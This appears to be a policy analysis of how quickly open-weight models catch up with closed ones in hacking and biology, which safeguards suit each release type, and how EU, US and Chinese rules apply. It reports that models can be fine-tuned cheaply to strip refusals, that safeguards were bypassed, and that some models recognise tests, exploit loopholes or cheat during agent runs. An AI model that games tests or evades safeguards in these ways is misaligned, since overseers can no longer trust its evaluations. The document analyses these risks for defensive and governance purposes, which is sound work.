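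Sources disagree about how much distillation helps open models catch up. An April 2026 White House memorandum said that distilled models do well on selected tests but do not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had recently stopped being reliably true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weak at building exploits. That would make sense if closed models refuse to write many exploits, leaving few answers to copy. However, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws through practice, and it came close to Mythos Preview within five months even though few outsiders could use that model. Stopping distillation would therefore probably lengthen the gap, but it would not prevent open models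 from catching up.

The gap also depends on a few companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, although both companies have published the weights of many other models. If Moonshot and Z.ai also withheld the weights of their best models, the gap would grow even if those models kept improving at the same speed. Shorter delays add to the gap too, such as the month between the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights, or Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3.

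### A calculation of what the delay is worth

Suppose a new closed model can find 10,000 unknown flaws in widely used software, and its developer gives access only to selected defenders. When an equally capable open model arrives, the number of flaws that attackers can still use is

flaws still open = 10,000 − (fixes per month × months of delay)

The figures are invented, apart from the lengths of the delay, which come from AISI's estimates.

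| Months of delay | Still open at 1,000 fixes a month | Still open at 200 fixes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,000 | 9,200 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 0 | 8,000 |

How quickly defenders fix flaws can matter more than how long closed release delays wide availability. Defenders who work quickly can leave fewer flaws open after four months than slow ones leave after ten.

A flaw also counts as fixed only when users have installed the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If fixes take two months to reach users, only those finished in the first two months of a four-month delay are in place when it ends. At 1,000 fixes a month, that would leave 8,000 flaws open instead of 6,000.

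### Whether the delay helps or hinders defenders

Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's case for delay rests on the head start that selected defenders got with Mythos Preview. Defenders without access can benefit too, because tests of closed models give them several months' notice of what attackers will soon be able to do. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. A hospital can prepare by replacing old systems and practising restoring its data from backups, neither of which requires AI.

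Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objects to a few closed-model companies controlling advanced defensive tools. Even trustworthy defenders can be denied access, as when a US order in June 2026 made Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, may not need the restricted model. Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. If defenders can do this, some attackers can too, and they could exploit flaws during the delay that remain unfixed because maintainers lacked access.

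The invented example can include both arguments. Suppose attackers can already find a fifth of the 10,000 flaws without the new model. Publishing it immediately would let attackers find all of them, but would also bring in more defenders, who would fix 2,000 flaws a month. The alternative is a five-month delay, after which an open model arrives and repairs speed up to the same 2,000 a month. One way to measure the danger is in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is a flaw that attackers can find staying open for a month:

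| Choice | During the delay | Afterwards | Total flaw-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | None | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Delay, with 1,000 fixes a month | 7,500 | 6,250 | 13,750 |
| Delay, with 200 fixes a month | 9,500 | 20,250 | 29,750 |

The delay cuts the danger by almost half if the selected defenders work quickly, but makes it worse if they are too few or too slow. This assumes that publication speeds up repairs. If maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, giving the model to everyone would add many reports but few fixes, and the delay would be better in both cases.

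A developer that restricts a model has good reason to give it to as many reliable defenders as it can, and to help them fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. Anthropic's partners searched productively, finding 10,000 vulnerabilities, but that count doesn't measure how many users were protected before GLM-5.3 arrived.

### Why the estimate does not carry over to biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. One reason is that hacking is unusually easy to practise. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model try thousands of times and learn from the results. Checking a biology procedure can take weeks in a laboratory. Open models might therefore catch up more slowly in practical biology than in hacking.

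Open models might catch up faster in biological knowledge, much of which is in textbooks and papers that every developer can use. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so this result cannot be used to estimate a gap in ability.

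For some biological skills, the delay may already be over. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024. The report put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so if a similar gap applied to biology, open models would have reached the same level by the end of 2024.

The same delay also helps less in biology because preparation takes longer. A software company can fix many flaws in six months. If a country needs three years to build vaccine factories and stockpile masks, six months is only a sixth of that time.

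### Why the newest closed models may have a different lead

Researchers can measure a gap only after an open model has closed it. When GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June 2026, open models had taken four months to reach the level closed models had reached in February, but how long they would take to reach June's level was still unknown. AISI said that its July result could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they have now done so, in about seven months.

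The best closed models have since improved. Martin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed the range that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to complete. No open model has yet matched this result, so it is not yet known how long the lead will last.

A gap in months also does not measure how much better the closed models are. In 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a model six months behind could complete tasks about 60% as long as those the leading model could. After a sudden jump like the one in April, a model six months behind could be one that never completes an attack the leading model can.

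All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Epoch notes that the leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, so public comparisons may understate the gap. If a developer uses such a model only internally, the longer lead gives outside defenders no extra time to prepare, because they have neither the model nor any warning of what it can do.

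## Choosing mitigations that fit the release

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new model without knowing how soon someone else will publish an equally capable one. Some measures are worth taking whether or not the developer releases the weights. An open release also needs work that can only be done before release, and it leaves some safeguards to hosting sites, companies and other people who use the model.

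### Measures for any release

Testing comes first, because the other choices depend on what the model can do. The tests should measure ability as well as willingness. If a model refuses a hacking task, the testers don't learn whether it could have done it, so they also need to test a version that doesn't refuse. This applies to closed models too, since people sometimes get past their safeguards.

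Testers also need to know how high a failure rate a clean result can rule out. If a model gives no dangerous answers in n independent attempts, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean attempts, the model could still give one dangerous answer in a thousand, so a service that received 100,000 similar requests a day could produce 100 dangerous answers daily.

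Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. One sign of this is a model that behaves worse in real use than in testing. Tse and colleagues also recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release. A developer that tested a model for sale through an API therefore can't rely on those results alone if it decides to publish the weights.

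Documentation passes on what the developer learned. It should cover the intended uses, known limits and test results. For models that reason at length before answering, Tse and colleagues would also include whether the developer monitors all of that reasoning or only the final answer. Documentation fails if it is vague or out of date, which often becomes clear when outsiders cannot reproduce the reported scores.

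An incident plan for a closed model names who may switch the model off and which earlier version would replace it. A plan for an open model needs a list of hosting sites and large users to warn, and a way to issue a corrected version quickly. Rehearsing the plan can expose gaps like those in OpenAI's response to its agents' message board.

The developer of a closed model has to protect the weights for as long as they are dangerous. With an open model, secrecy matters until release, since a leak would cut short any remaining checks. After release, the developer can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the files, so that people can confirm their copy is unaltered.

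### Filtering the training data

It is easier to stop a model from learning something dangerous than to make it forget. This makes filtering the training data especially useful for open models, whose users can remove most other safeguards.

In *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands an attack. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the data. A simple program flagged documents containing terms common in texts about biological threats. In the fuller version of the filter, a classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove. They report that this filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

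The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards were added after training. The filtered models also matched unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

These results are encouraging, but the models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. The experiment also used questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so it did not measure whether anyone could build a weapon. The filter removed many harmless documents as well, which could matter more to a biologist than to the average user.

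Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole technical field. Casper and colleagues report that it does not provide lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language, or against knowledge of some very narrow scientific topics. Developers may also discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean starting again. They can reduce this risk by first training a small model on the filtered data and trying to teach it what they removed.

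### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered biological material out of gpt-oss's training data too, but Casper and colleagues describe this as ineffective, citing the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues. They suspect the details of filtering matter a great deal. Exact comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much compute it used for filtering.

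The tests also differed in that Wallace and colleagues let their modified model search the web while it worked on biology tasks. O'Brien and colleagues had found that a filtered model can use dangerous information when it is supplied, and a search tool supplies it. The larger gpt-oss model also has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and may be better at interpreting what it finds. These differences probably explain part of the gap, though nobody has tested them separately.

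A developer should therefore test a filtered model both with and without outside sources. If it does badly alone but well with a search engine, filtering protects only against people who can't find the right documents.

Filtering the original training data also cannot stop a model from gaining dangerous skills in later training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to later training, so a stricter filter would not have removed the training that produced them. Z.ai could have left out the tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws, but defenders would then have had a weaker tool.

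### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model's safeguards against later changes. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective. In another, called unlearning, the developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

Unlearning has a poor record so far. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have reversed the effects of leading methods with very little further training. They also cite research showing that the usual tests can make such safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer should therefore ask outsiders to attack the model in ways the developer did not prepare for.

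Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards expensive. Anthropic estimates that removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200. If better training raised that to $120,000, most hobbyists would give up. But if one group paid for it and 5,000 people downloaded the altered model, the cost would be $24 per user. Tamper resistance works better when hosting sites also remove altered copies, and the appearance of such copies is the clearest sign that tamper resistance has failed.

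Modular training keeps a dangerous skill in a separate part of the model that the developer can remove before release. In its July statement on open models, Anthropic cites its research on this with AE Studio, a technology company that also works on AI safety, as a promising way to make such models safer.

*Beyond Data Filtering*, published by Igor Shilov and colleagues in December 2025, describes an earlier method of this kind. The developer reserves some of the model's weights for a sensitive subject, such as biology. Training on text labelled as biology changes only those weights, and the developer deletes them after training, which removes much of the model's knowledge of biology. The method tolerates some labelling mistakes because unlabelled biology texts also tend to affect the reserved weights most. In an experiment with a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the biology knowledge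 took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a common form of unlearning.

A developer could use one training run to produce an open model without the sensitive part and a closed model that includes it for approved laboratories. The developer would have to guard the withheld part, since a leak could restore the skill to the open model. The sensitive knowledge might also spread into the rest of the model, in which case the open model would quickly regain the skill when testers retrained it. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this separation only at small scale, so developers should not yet rely on it for a dangerous model.

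### Tests that assume the safeguards are gone

Before publishing weights, a developer should modify the model as a capable attacker could and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider this testing necessary because ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

The safety gap is the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. If a model completes 2% of a set of harmful tasks with its safeguards and 40% once they are removed, the gap is 38 percentage points, and an open release should be judged by the 40%. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap grows with model size. A small model might be unable to help with a harmful task even if it didn't refuse, while a larger model can do more once its refusals are removed.

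These tests cannot cover everything people might do with the model over several years. They underestimate the risk if the developer's staff are less skilled or persistent than later attackers, or if new tools make the model more useful. The developer can check for this by testing popular modified copies after release. If one scores well above the estimated worst case, the estimate was too low, and the developer can warn others and use a larger margin next time.

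### Stricter thresholds for open models

Developers need a rule for acting on test results. The framework by Tse and colleagues sets a lower capability threshold for open release than for closed release, because an ability that would be acceptable behind a provider's safeguards may be too dangerous to release openly.

Four considerations determine where the threshold lies:

- The deployment environment is where and how people will use the model, including whether anyone oversees it.
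- The threat source is who might cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards, especially any skill that attackers currently lack.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. For example, a model that exploits known software flaws is less dangerous if nearly everyone installs updates within a day. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models might rise over time if open release helps people build better defences.

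The result is one of three zones. In the green zone, even modified versions pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after publication, hosting sites and other organisations have to respond.

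The framework is right to judge an open model by what people could turn it into. But it gives no numerical cut-offs and leaves the decision to an overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. A society's resilience is also hard to measure when the weights are available worldwide, because a well-defended bank and a small clinic with old computers become exposed on the same day.

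Developers can reduce wishful thinking by writing down, before testing, which results would stop a release. These criteria help only if some plausible result would meet them.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows what a staged release can achieve and how hard its effects are to judge from outside the company. Z.ai acknowledges in the model card that the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, it completed 130 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

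Outsiders had already helped test the model. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It reports 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, with more than 1,000 of the flaws rated medium or high severity. Axios relays Z.ai's claim of a similar number but describes the flaws as critical or high severity, so it isn't clear how many were urgent.

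The release then went through several steps:

1. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced the model and gave selected partners access in controlled environments.
2. Access widened while Z.ai held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists access through an API and subscriptions that started at $18 a month.
3. On 28 August, after two more weeks of safety evaluation, Z.ai published the weights.

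Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI is not neutral, since it later wrote its framework with Z.ai and used this release as an example, but the delay did set a precedent.

Less is known about what the delay changed. Z.ai told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the training is sure to remain in a copy that someone runs privately. In the model card, Z.ai gives no results from the safety evaluation and does not say whether the evaluation led it to alter the weights. Reporting how often testers got past the safeguards before and after the two-week delay would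 have been more informative.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a standard open source licence but changed the terms for GLM-5.3. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the new licence requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review if they want to offer the model as a service to others. The review could be useful because these companies have many customers, but smaller hosts are exempt and criminals will ignore the requirement.

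The delay also did not cover the whole model family. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still delayed. Flash has 320 billion weights, compared with 753 billion in the full model. Anyone staging a release should test smaller versions separately, because they are easier to run and may retain much of the dangerous skill.

Two weeks gives defenders little time, since even Firefox typically takes longer to deliver a fix. Staging is also better at revealing accidents and careless misuse than serious attacks, because a patient attacker can wait for the weights. In Anthropic's tests a month later, simple techniques often got past the safeguards, which suggests that the remaining protection was weak.

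A better plan would tie each step to a result instead of a date. A developer might wait until maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws its partners found, and until outside testers could no longer restore the most dangerous skills cheaply. If the second condition cannot be met, the model should stay behind an API. Srikumar and colleagues point out that even limited access can lead to a leak, so developers should keep the group with early access small if a leak would be dangerous.

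### Dividing the work

For an open model, several groups have to share the work that a closed provider can often do alone. Srikumar and colleagues use sexual images made without consent as an example. Besides what the developer and hosting sites can do, people who adapt the model can add content filters, and application builders can let users report such images. Social media companies can then limit the spread of any that get through.

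The table sets out all fifteen of their measures, the groups they consider mainly responsible, and ways to notice that a measure isn't working.

| Measure | Mainly responsible | How it can fail | Possible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | Developer | Harmful material gets through | The model knows the removed topics |
| Test for safety and misuse | Developer | Testers overlook a danger | Outsiders get more out of the model |
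| Label AI-generated content | Developer, application builder | Users remove the label | Detectors miss known AI content |
| Provide guidance and safety tools | Developer | Others ignore them | Products lack basic filters |
| Forbid harmful uses in the licence | Developer | Nobody enforces it | Known violations have no consequences |
| Moderate hosted models | Host | Rules are unclear or uneven | Similar models get different treatment |
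| Add safeguards for a particular use | Adapter, application builder | Small teams lack time or foresight | Users report harms nobody tested for |
| Release in stages | Developer | The weights leak | Copies appear early |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Developer | Fine-tuning removes them | Altered copies obey harmful requests |
| Add a fingerprint to the weights | Developer | Modifications erase it | Known copies no longer match |
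| Monitor misuse and feedback | Developer, application builder | Private use stays hidden | Victims or police find cases first |
| Set up incident reporting | Developer, host, application builder | People don't know where to report | Incidents reach the press first |
| Penalise violations | Host, application builder | Banned users return | The same files reappear |
| Plan for incidents and withdrawal | Developer, host | Old copies stay in use | A faulty version still gets downloads |
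| Publish transparency reports | Developer, host, application builder | Companies count differently | Nobody can compare the figures |

Developers have a main role in twelve of the measures, application builders in six, hosts in five and adapters in only one, although Srikumar and colleagues suggest a supporting role for adapters in seven more. This looks like too small a role, because an adapter can weaken a model's safeguards by accident and is often the first person able to notice. Testing the changed model should be one of the adapter's main duties.

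Some measures create problems for the groups that carry them out. If a hosting site reviews every model before accepting it, programmers cannot share frequent small changes as easily, and the site might come to look more like a publisher than a neutral platform. A restrictive licence can drive users to a less restricted model whose developer has invested less in safety. It makes more sense for hosts to limit checks before upload to the few models that could do serious harm, and to respond to reports about the rest.

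### What organisations running an open model must add

A company that runs an open model on its own servers takes over much of a closed provider's job. It cannot count on the model to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models' hacking skills.

The company can start with a filter on requests and answers. Meta publishes one called Llama Guard. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released another, Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size, but the company should test it on its own cases.

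Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If the filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model fails to refuse half of those, 5% get through. If the requests that get past the filter also tend to get past the model, the figure could be close to 10%. The company can check for this by regularly sending test requests that both layers should block.

The company also needs to control who can use the model, keep logs, and limit what the model can do with other software. For example, a model that answers questions about invoices doesn't need permission to pay them. If the company fine-tunes the model, it should repeat its safety tests before using the new version. Someone should be responsible for following the developer's warnings and installing fixes.

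Agents need particular care because they can act on a mistake before anyone sees it. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ widely in how they behave as agents, with open models doing worst. But Gray Swan, a security startup, found in its December 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, cheated in 62.8% of runs. A company should therefore test the exact model and tools it plans to use, whether or not the weights are public.

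### Gaps that SaferAI found

In SaferAI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 refused no hacking or sensitive biology tasks, which shows how far a developer's practice can fall short of these recommendations. The Next Web also reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model, so outsiders could not know which test results, if any, would have stopped its release.

Leaving out refusals removes some protection against casual misuse for little benefit, but the missing framework is a more serious problem. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that risk depends on safeguards as well as capability, and that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. He also thinks attackers can adapt to new models much faster than hospitals can.

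Z.ai's practice has since improved. Two months after releasing GLM-5.2, it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and in November it published a framework with Concordia AI. But the framework is general guidance for developers and doesn't specify which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in or what result would have kept its weights private, so part of the gap SaferAI found remains.

### A worked decision for two models

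Suppose a developer has two new models. One summarises documents and fails at hacking even after experts retrain it. The other can build working attacks on widely used software. The developer estimates, in millions of dollars a year, what each model would add to existing benefits and harms:

net benefit = benefit − harm without safeguards × (1 − share prevented)

All figures are invented and based on the assumption that safeguards prevent 80% of the harm from a closed model but only 5% of the harm from an open one.

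| Model and release | Benefit | Harm without safeguards | Harm remaining | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, closed | 1 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| Weak, open | 2 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 1.981 |
| Strong, closed | 150 | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Strong, open | 250 | 500 | 475 | −225 |

The weak model does more good if the developer publishes it. An open release would need only a brief test, clear documentation and a contact for reports. If the developer keeps the model closed, it needs ordinary account security and a way to correct faults, but elaborate checks on customers would be too burdensome for the harm they prevent. In either case, the developer should reconsider these choices if someone finds a way to make the model much better at hacking. The developer could change the closed version's safeguards immediately, but with the open version it would have to warn users and ask hosts to remove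 dangerous copies.

The strong model should start closed. The developer needs to secure the weights, verify users who get access to its most dangerous capabilities, monitor their work and be able to revoke their access. It should also give access to many defenders, including small ones. Repeated successful attacks through the service would show that the safeguards prevent less than the assumed 80% of the harm. If they prevented only 60%, the remaining harm would be 200 and the closed release would do more harm than good, so the developer would have to restrict access further.

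Publishing the strong model is better only if its harm without safeguards falls below about 133. If defenders use the closed model to fix enough flaws to reduce this harm to 120, the net benefit would be 136 for an open release and 126 for a closed one. But that advantage is small and the estimates are rough, so the developer should wait for a wider margin. It can still publish the weights later, but it could not take them back if it had underestimated the harm.

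If another developer published an equally capable model, the harm that this one adds would also fall. Its benefits would probably fall too, because defenders would already have a similar tool. The developer would need to redo the whole calculation and still consider the combined risk of both releases. If it then decided to publish the weights, it should first complete the worst-case tests, warn software maintainers and arrange with hosts to remove versions made for attacks. It should also keep testing modified copies, since one that costs little to run and works on ordinary computers could reach far more attackers than the original estimate assumed.

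## What laws and governments require of each

Developers in Europe and the United States made most of these choices voluntarily until August 2025, when the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A California law took effect in January 2026. Under both laws, a developer's duties depend much more on how powerful its model is likely to be than on how it releases the model.

### The EU's basic duties

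The AI Act's name for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, counts a model as one if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. For a language model, the number of calculations is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 2 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations, so even fairly small models can qualify, though a simple spelling corrector would not.

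The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for companies that provide such models:

- Keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request.
- Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two do not apply to open-source models. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer must not make money from the model. A model whose licence has special terms for large companies, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, would probably not qualify.

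The other two duties remain because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. None of the four duties requires anyone to make a model safer. For most models, EU law only requires the developer to document the model, and it exempts open-source developers from some of that documentation.

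### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act requires providers of foundation models to reduce risks only if their models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users, and a provider can try to show that a model above it doesn't pose a systemic risk. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

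The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Recital 104 states that transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse such models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that their open-source providers have the additional duties too. This makes sense because an open model is easier to inspect but no less able to exploit a software flaw.

The computing threshold is less convincing. The open model Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that it took just over half the threshold amount of computing. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its developer has no duty under the Act to reduce systemic risks.

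People who modify a model can also acquire a provider's duties, particularly if they use more than a third of the computing used to train it originally. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals would buy perhaps a thousandth of that computing. A company can therefore weaken a model's safeguards considerably without taking on the original developer's duties.

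### How the Code of Practice treats published weights

Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or by other adequate means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments on safety and security. Companies that sign must define measurable levels of risk, assess each model before release and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

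An open developer cannot filter the requests strangers make to its model, and the Code does not require it to. The Code lists filters, trained refusals and staged access as examples, and requires measures that suit "the model's release and distribution strategy". The measures must also be robust enough against attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. An open developer would struggle to meet this standard with refusals that an experienced team can remove for $1,200. It would need either a more durable safeguard, such as filtered training data, or evidence that the model is acceptable without its safeguards.

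Other commitments bend in similar ways:

- Developers have to watch for problems after release, but they can do this by following public forums and software repositories or collecting reports from users.
- They have to give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so.
- They have to protect the weights from theft until they publish or delete them. A model less capable than some open model is exempt, since a thief could simply download the better one.

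The last exemption uses a moving baseline. Whenever a more capable open model appears, developers may stop protecting another group of closed ones.

If the risks become unacceptable, the Code's signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". An open developer cannot recall copies, so it has to rely almost entirely on the assessment before release. That assessment must include a safety margin in case people disable the safeguards. The Code therefore holds open models to a stricter standard in practice, even though it has no separate threshold for them.

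### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year, which ended on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

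The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports on an open letter from safety groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who object that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

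The attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some support. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply whether or not a developer publishes its model weights. Both focus on the largest developers and require them to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

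| | EU, systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company revenue | Any | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
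| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use. The largest developers have to assess whether models they use only in-house could cause a catastrophe, and regularly send the state a summary. This requirement could apply to a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, if it was large enough. Developers also have to describe how they protect unreleased weights, a duty that no longer applies to a model once they publish its weights.

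These thresholds would miss some capable models. Epoch speculatively estimates that even GPT-5 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of 10²⁶. A well-funded startup with little revenue could publish one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the main duties.

In 2024, California had considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, so legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people would use them.

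### Chinese rules for services and guidance for open models

China's binding rules mainly concern services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to control harmful content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The rules exempt research and development that does not serve the public. A company that runs a chatbot on GLM-5.3 in China therefore has clear duties, but Z.ai does not have to pass any specific test before publishing weights for the rest of the world.

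Official guidance goes further. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, is not binding, but it treats open models as a source of risk because criminals can adapt them and products built on them can inherit their flaws. Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework for open models is more detailed but also voluntary. More broadly, *Beyond the Binary* concluded that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open models.

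### From monitoring to intervention in the United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict open models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor them for early signs of danger. One proposed sign was the capabilities of the best closed models, which open models would probably match within months or years. NTIA acknowledged that its report left out models with fewer than 10 billion weights, although small models might become just as capable.

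Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos from the public counts as a warning about future open models under the indicator in NTIA's report. But President Trump had already revoked the executive order behind that report in January 2025. CAISI has since tested several Chinese open models, which provides some of the evidence NTIA wanted, but no federal law sets out what should happen if the results are alarming.

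On 2 June 2026, Trump issued an executive order that created a voluntary process for AI companies and the government to cooperate on releasing advanced models. Ten days later, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, with more safeguards for general use. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get past these safeguards and use the model's full hacking abilities.

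The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the company called the order disproportionate.

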